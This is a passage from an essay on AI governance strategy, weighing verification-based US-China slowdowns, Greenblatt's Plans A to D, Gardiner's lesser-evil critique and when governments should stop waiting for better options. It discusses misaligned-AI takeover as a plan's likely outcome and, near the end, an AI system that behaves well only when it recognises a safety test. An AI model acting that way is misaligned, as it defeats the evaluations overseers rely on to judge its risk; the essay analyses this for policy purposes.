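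The plan's safeguard is that each country could destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could reach them, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China retaliated, both would lose most of their data centres, along with the factories and robots that could rebuild them. China's computing power would also fall from about half of America's to about a tenth, so a Chinese government that cared mainly about winning would do better to join the race than to retaliate.

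How much harm a failed Plan A could do depends on the risk without an agreement. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk without an agreement is 10%, a failed Plan A might be far more dangerous than no plan.

Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite arrangement, in which governments freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, whereas people would strongly resist destroying chips they already had. But software improvements can leak to secret projects, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller models whose reasoning nobody can read.

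Bostrom lists other ways for a partial success to backfire. If governments pause too early, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If a pause exempts national security, developers may move their work to the military, where there is less public oversight. Gan also finds that a partial measure can backfire, because limits on the leader alone can raise the global risk.

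None of this shows that carrying out only part of a plan is usually harmful, but a government should first ask what that part would do if the rest never happened. Better tests of AI systems would still be useful without a treaty, whereas a huge stock of idle computing power could be disastrous.

### Gardiner on lesser evils

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has criticised a common argument for research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight). Supporters say that if countries fail to cut emissions, people may eventually have to choose between geoengineering and a climate catastrophe. They argue that geoengineering would then be the lesser evil, so scientists should prepare for it now.

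Gardiner objects that the people making this argument can still prevent the emergency. If they let it happen and then call geoengineering the lesser evil, they draw attention away from their own failure. They would also owe the people they had endangered much more than a risky technology. And a political system that failed to cut emissions might also manage geoengineering badly.

Parts of the AI industry are open to the same criticism. A company that says it must build dangerous AI because a less careful rival would otherwise build it has often helped create the race. Anthropic cited competition when it withdrew its promise to pause, while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A government that refuses to fund verification research will likewise have a poor excuse if it later rejects an agreement as unverifiable.

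The comparison is weaker in other ways. Much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on later generations, but an AI catastrophe could kill the people who ran the race, so they have less to gain from letting a better option lapse, at least if they believe in the danger. Some of the people who have to choose, such as a newly elected government, will also have had no part in creating the situation. Blame does not change the risks, so even a government that caused the problem should take the safest remaining option, even if it carries a 40% risk. Gardiner's argument is a reason to demand more of that government afterwards, including continued work on a replacement.

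Preparing a lesser evil as a fallback may also reduce the effort people put into avoiding it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an agreement with a 15% risk, and that otherwise companies race with a 75% risk. The total risk is 63%. A fallback that cut the risk of the race to 40% would be worth having even if it halved the chance of an agreement, because the total would fall to 37.5%. But a fallback that halved the chance of an agreement and cut the risk of the race only to 70% would raise the total to 64.5%.

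### Plans for different amounts of political will

Greenblatt's Plans A to D are ranked by how much political will exists to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China | Slow down together under verification |
| B | The US government | Gain time for US developers, possibly by sabotaging rivals |
| C | The leading company | Spend its lead on safety |
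| D | A few safety staff | Reduce the danger while the company carries on |

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which is based on a rough draft that accompanies *AI 2040*, explains how a responsible company could carry out Plan C. The company is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors. It keeps improving its AI systems until they are capable enough to take over AI safety research. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough for that job, but saves the rest so that the AI systems can also proceed carefully.

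The timing resembles Bostrom's late pause, but the plan is desperate. The draft concedes that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. The plan accepts some risk of losing control earlier to have more time later, when AI can do more of the safety work. There are exceptions to this timing. For example, if China advances mainly by copying leaked American models, an American company loses almost nothing by slowing down early, because China slows down too.

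Plan C also includes work that could make Plan A or B possible. The company would use its AI to develop verification technology and show governments the danger. Someone following a fallback plan can therefore keep looking for a better one.

In Plan D, the company may train stronger systems whatever its safety staff advise. The staff might have to study those systems as they appear and finish only the most basic research before the company relies on them.

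*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends preparing for several scenarios. According to the paper, MIRI's report favours a halt because a halt depends on the fewest conditions. Counting conditions is a useful check, because a plan that needs five independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, works only about a third of the time, compared with 64% for a plan that needs two. But a plan with one very unlikely condition can be less likely to work than a plan with five likely ones, and a halt needs rival governments to agree, which may be very unlikely.

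### If coordination fails

Under the weak version of the argument, a government whose talks have failed takes the least-bad option and keeps looking for a better one. For example, it could regulate its own companies in ways that inspectors could later check, and keep a small team working on verification.

The strong version still leaves a government with the default option, so it suits a company better. The roadmap draft describes "self immolation", in which the leading developer drops out of the race by no longer improving its AI, and gives its safety research to the competitors that overtake it. The draft calls this unlikely, since chief executives would resist falling behind, and competitors might not use the research. It also suggests that people may later see stopping as the obviously right choice.

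A government needs to decide in advance what would make it stop waiting. Repeated failure is one kind of evidence that a new option may not be possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the option is possible and, if it is, a 30% chance of completing it in any given year. The chance of success is 15% in the first year, about 12% after one failed year, and just under 10% after two. If the new option would lower risk by 10 percentage points and each year of waiting adds 1 point, the government should stop after the second failure, because the expected benefit of waiting another year is then slightly less than the added risk.

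The search should stop sooner if a necessary condition turns out to be impossible. A rival's refusal to let inspectors into even one data centre would be evidence of this, though a single refusal might be a bargaining tactic. The search for a verifiable treaty could also end if training dangerous AI came to need less computing power. Astral Codex Ten argues that once people can train it on the kind of computers universities own, no government can be sure that others are keeping an agreement.

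Evidence that the least-bad option is safer than it seemed is also a reason to stop waiting. Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 50% risk would pass three such tests in a row only 12.5% of the time, while one with a 10% risk would do so 73% of the time. A run of passes therefore makes a very high risk less likely and reduces the expected gain from finding a new option. But such tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and they would be much less useful for a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

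Once a government stops waiting, it should still keep a smaller search going until the same people and money would reduce the risk more elsewhere. A new leader in a rival country or a serious AI incident could be a reason to expand the search again.

Bostrom warns that a pause can continue indefinitely because, whenever the launch date arrives, the people in charge decide to wait a little longer. A government that has taken a supposedly temporary option can postpone replacing it in the same way. It could guard against both kinds of delay by publishing its estimates of p, r, s and d and setting a date for people with no stake in the decision to review and revise them.
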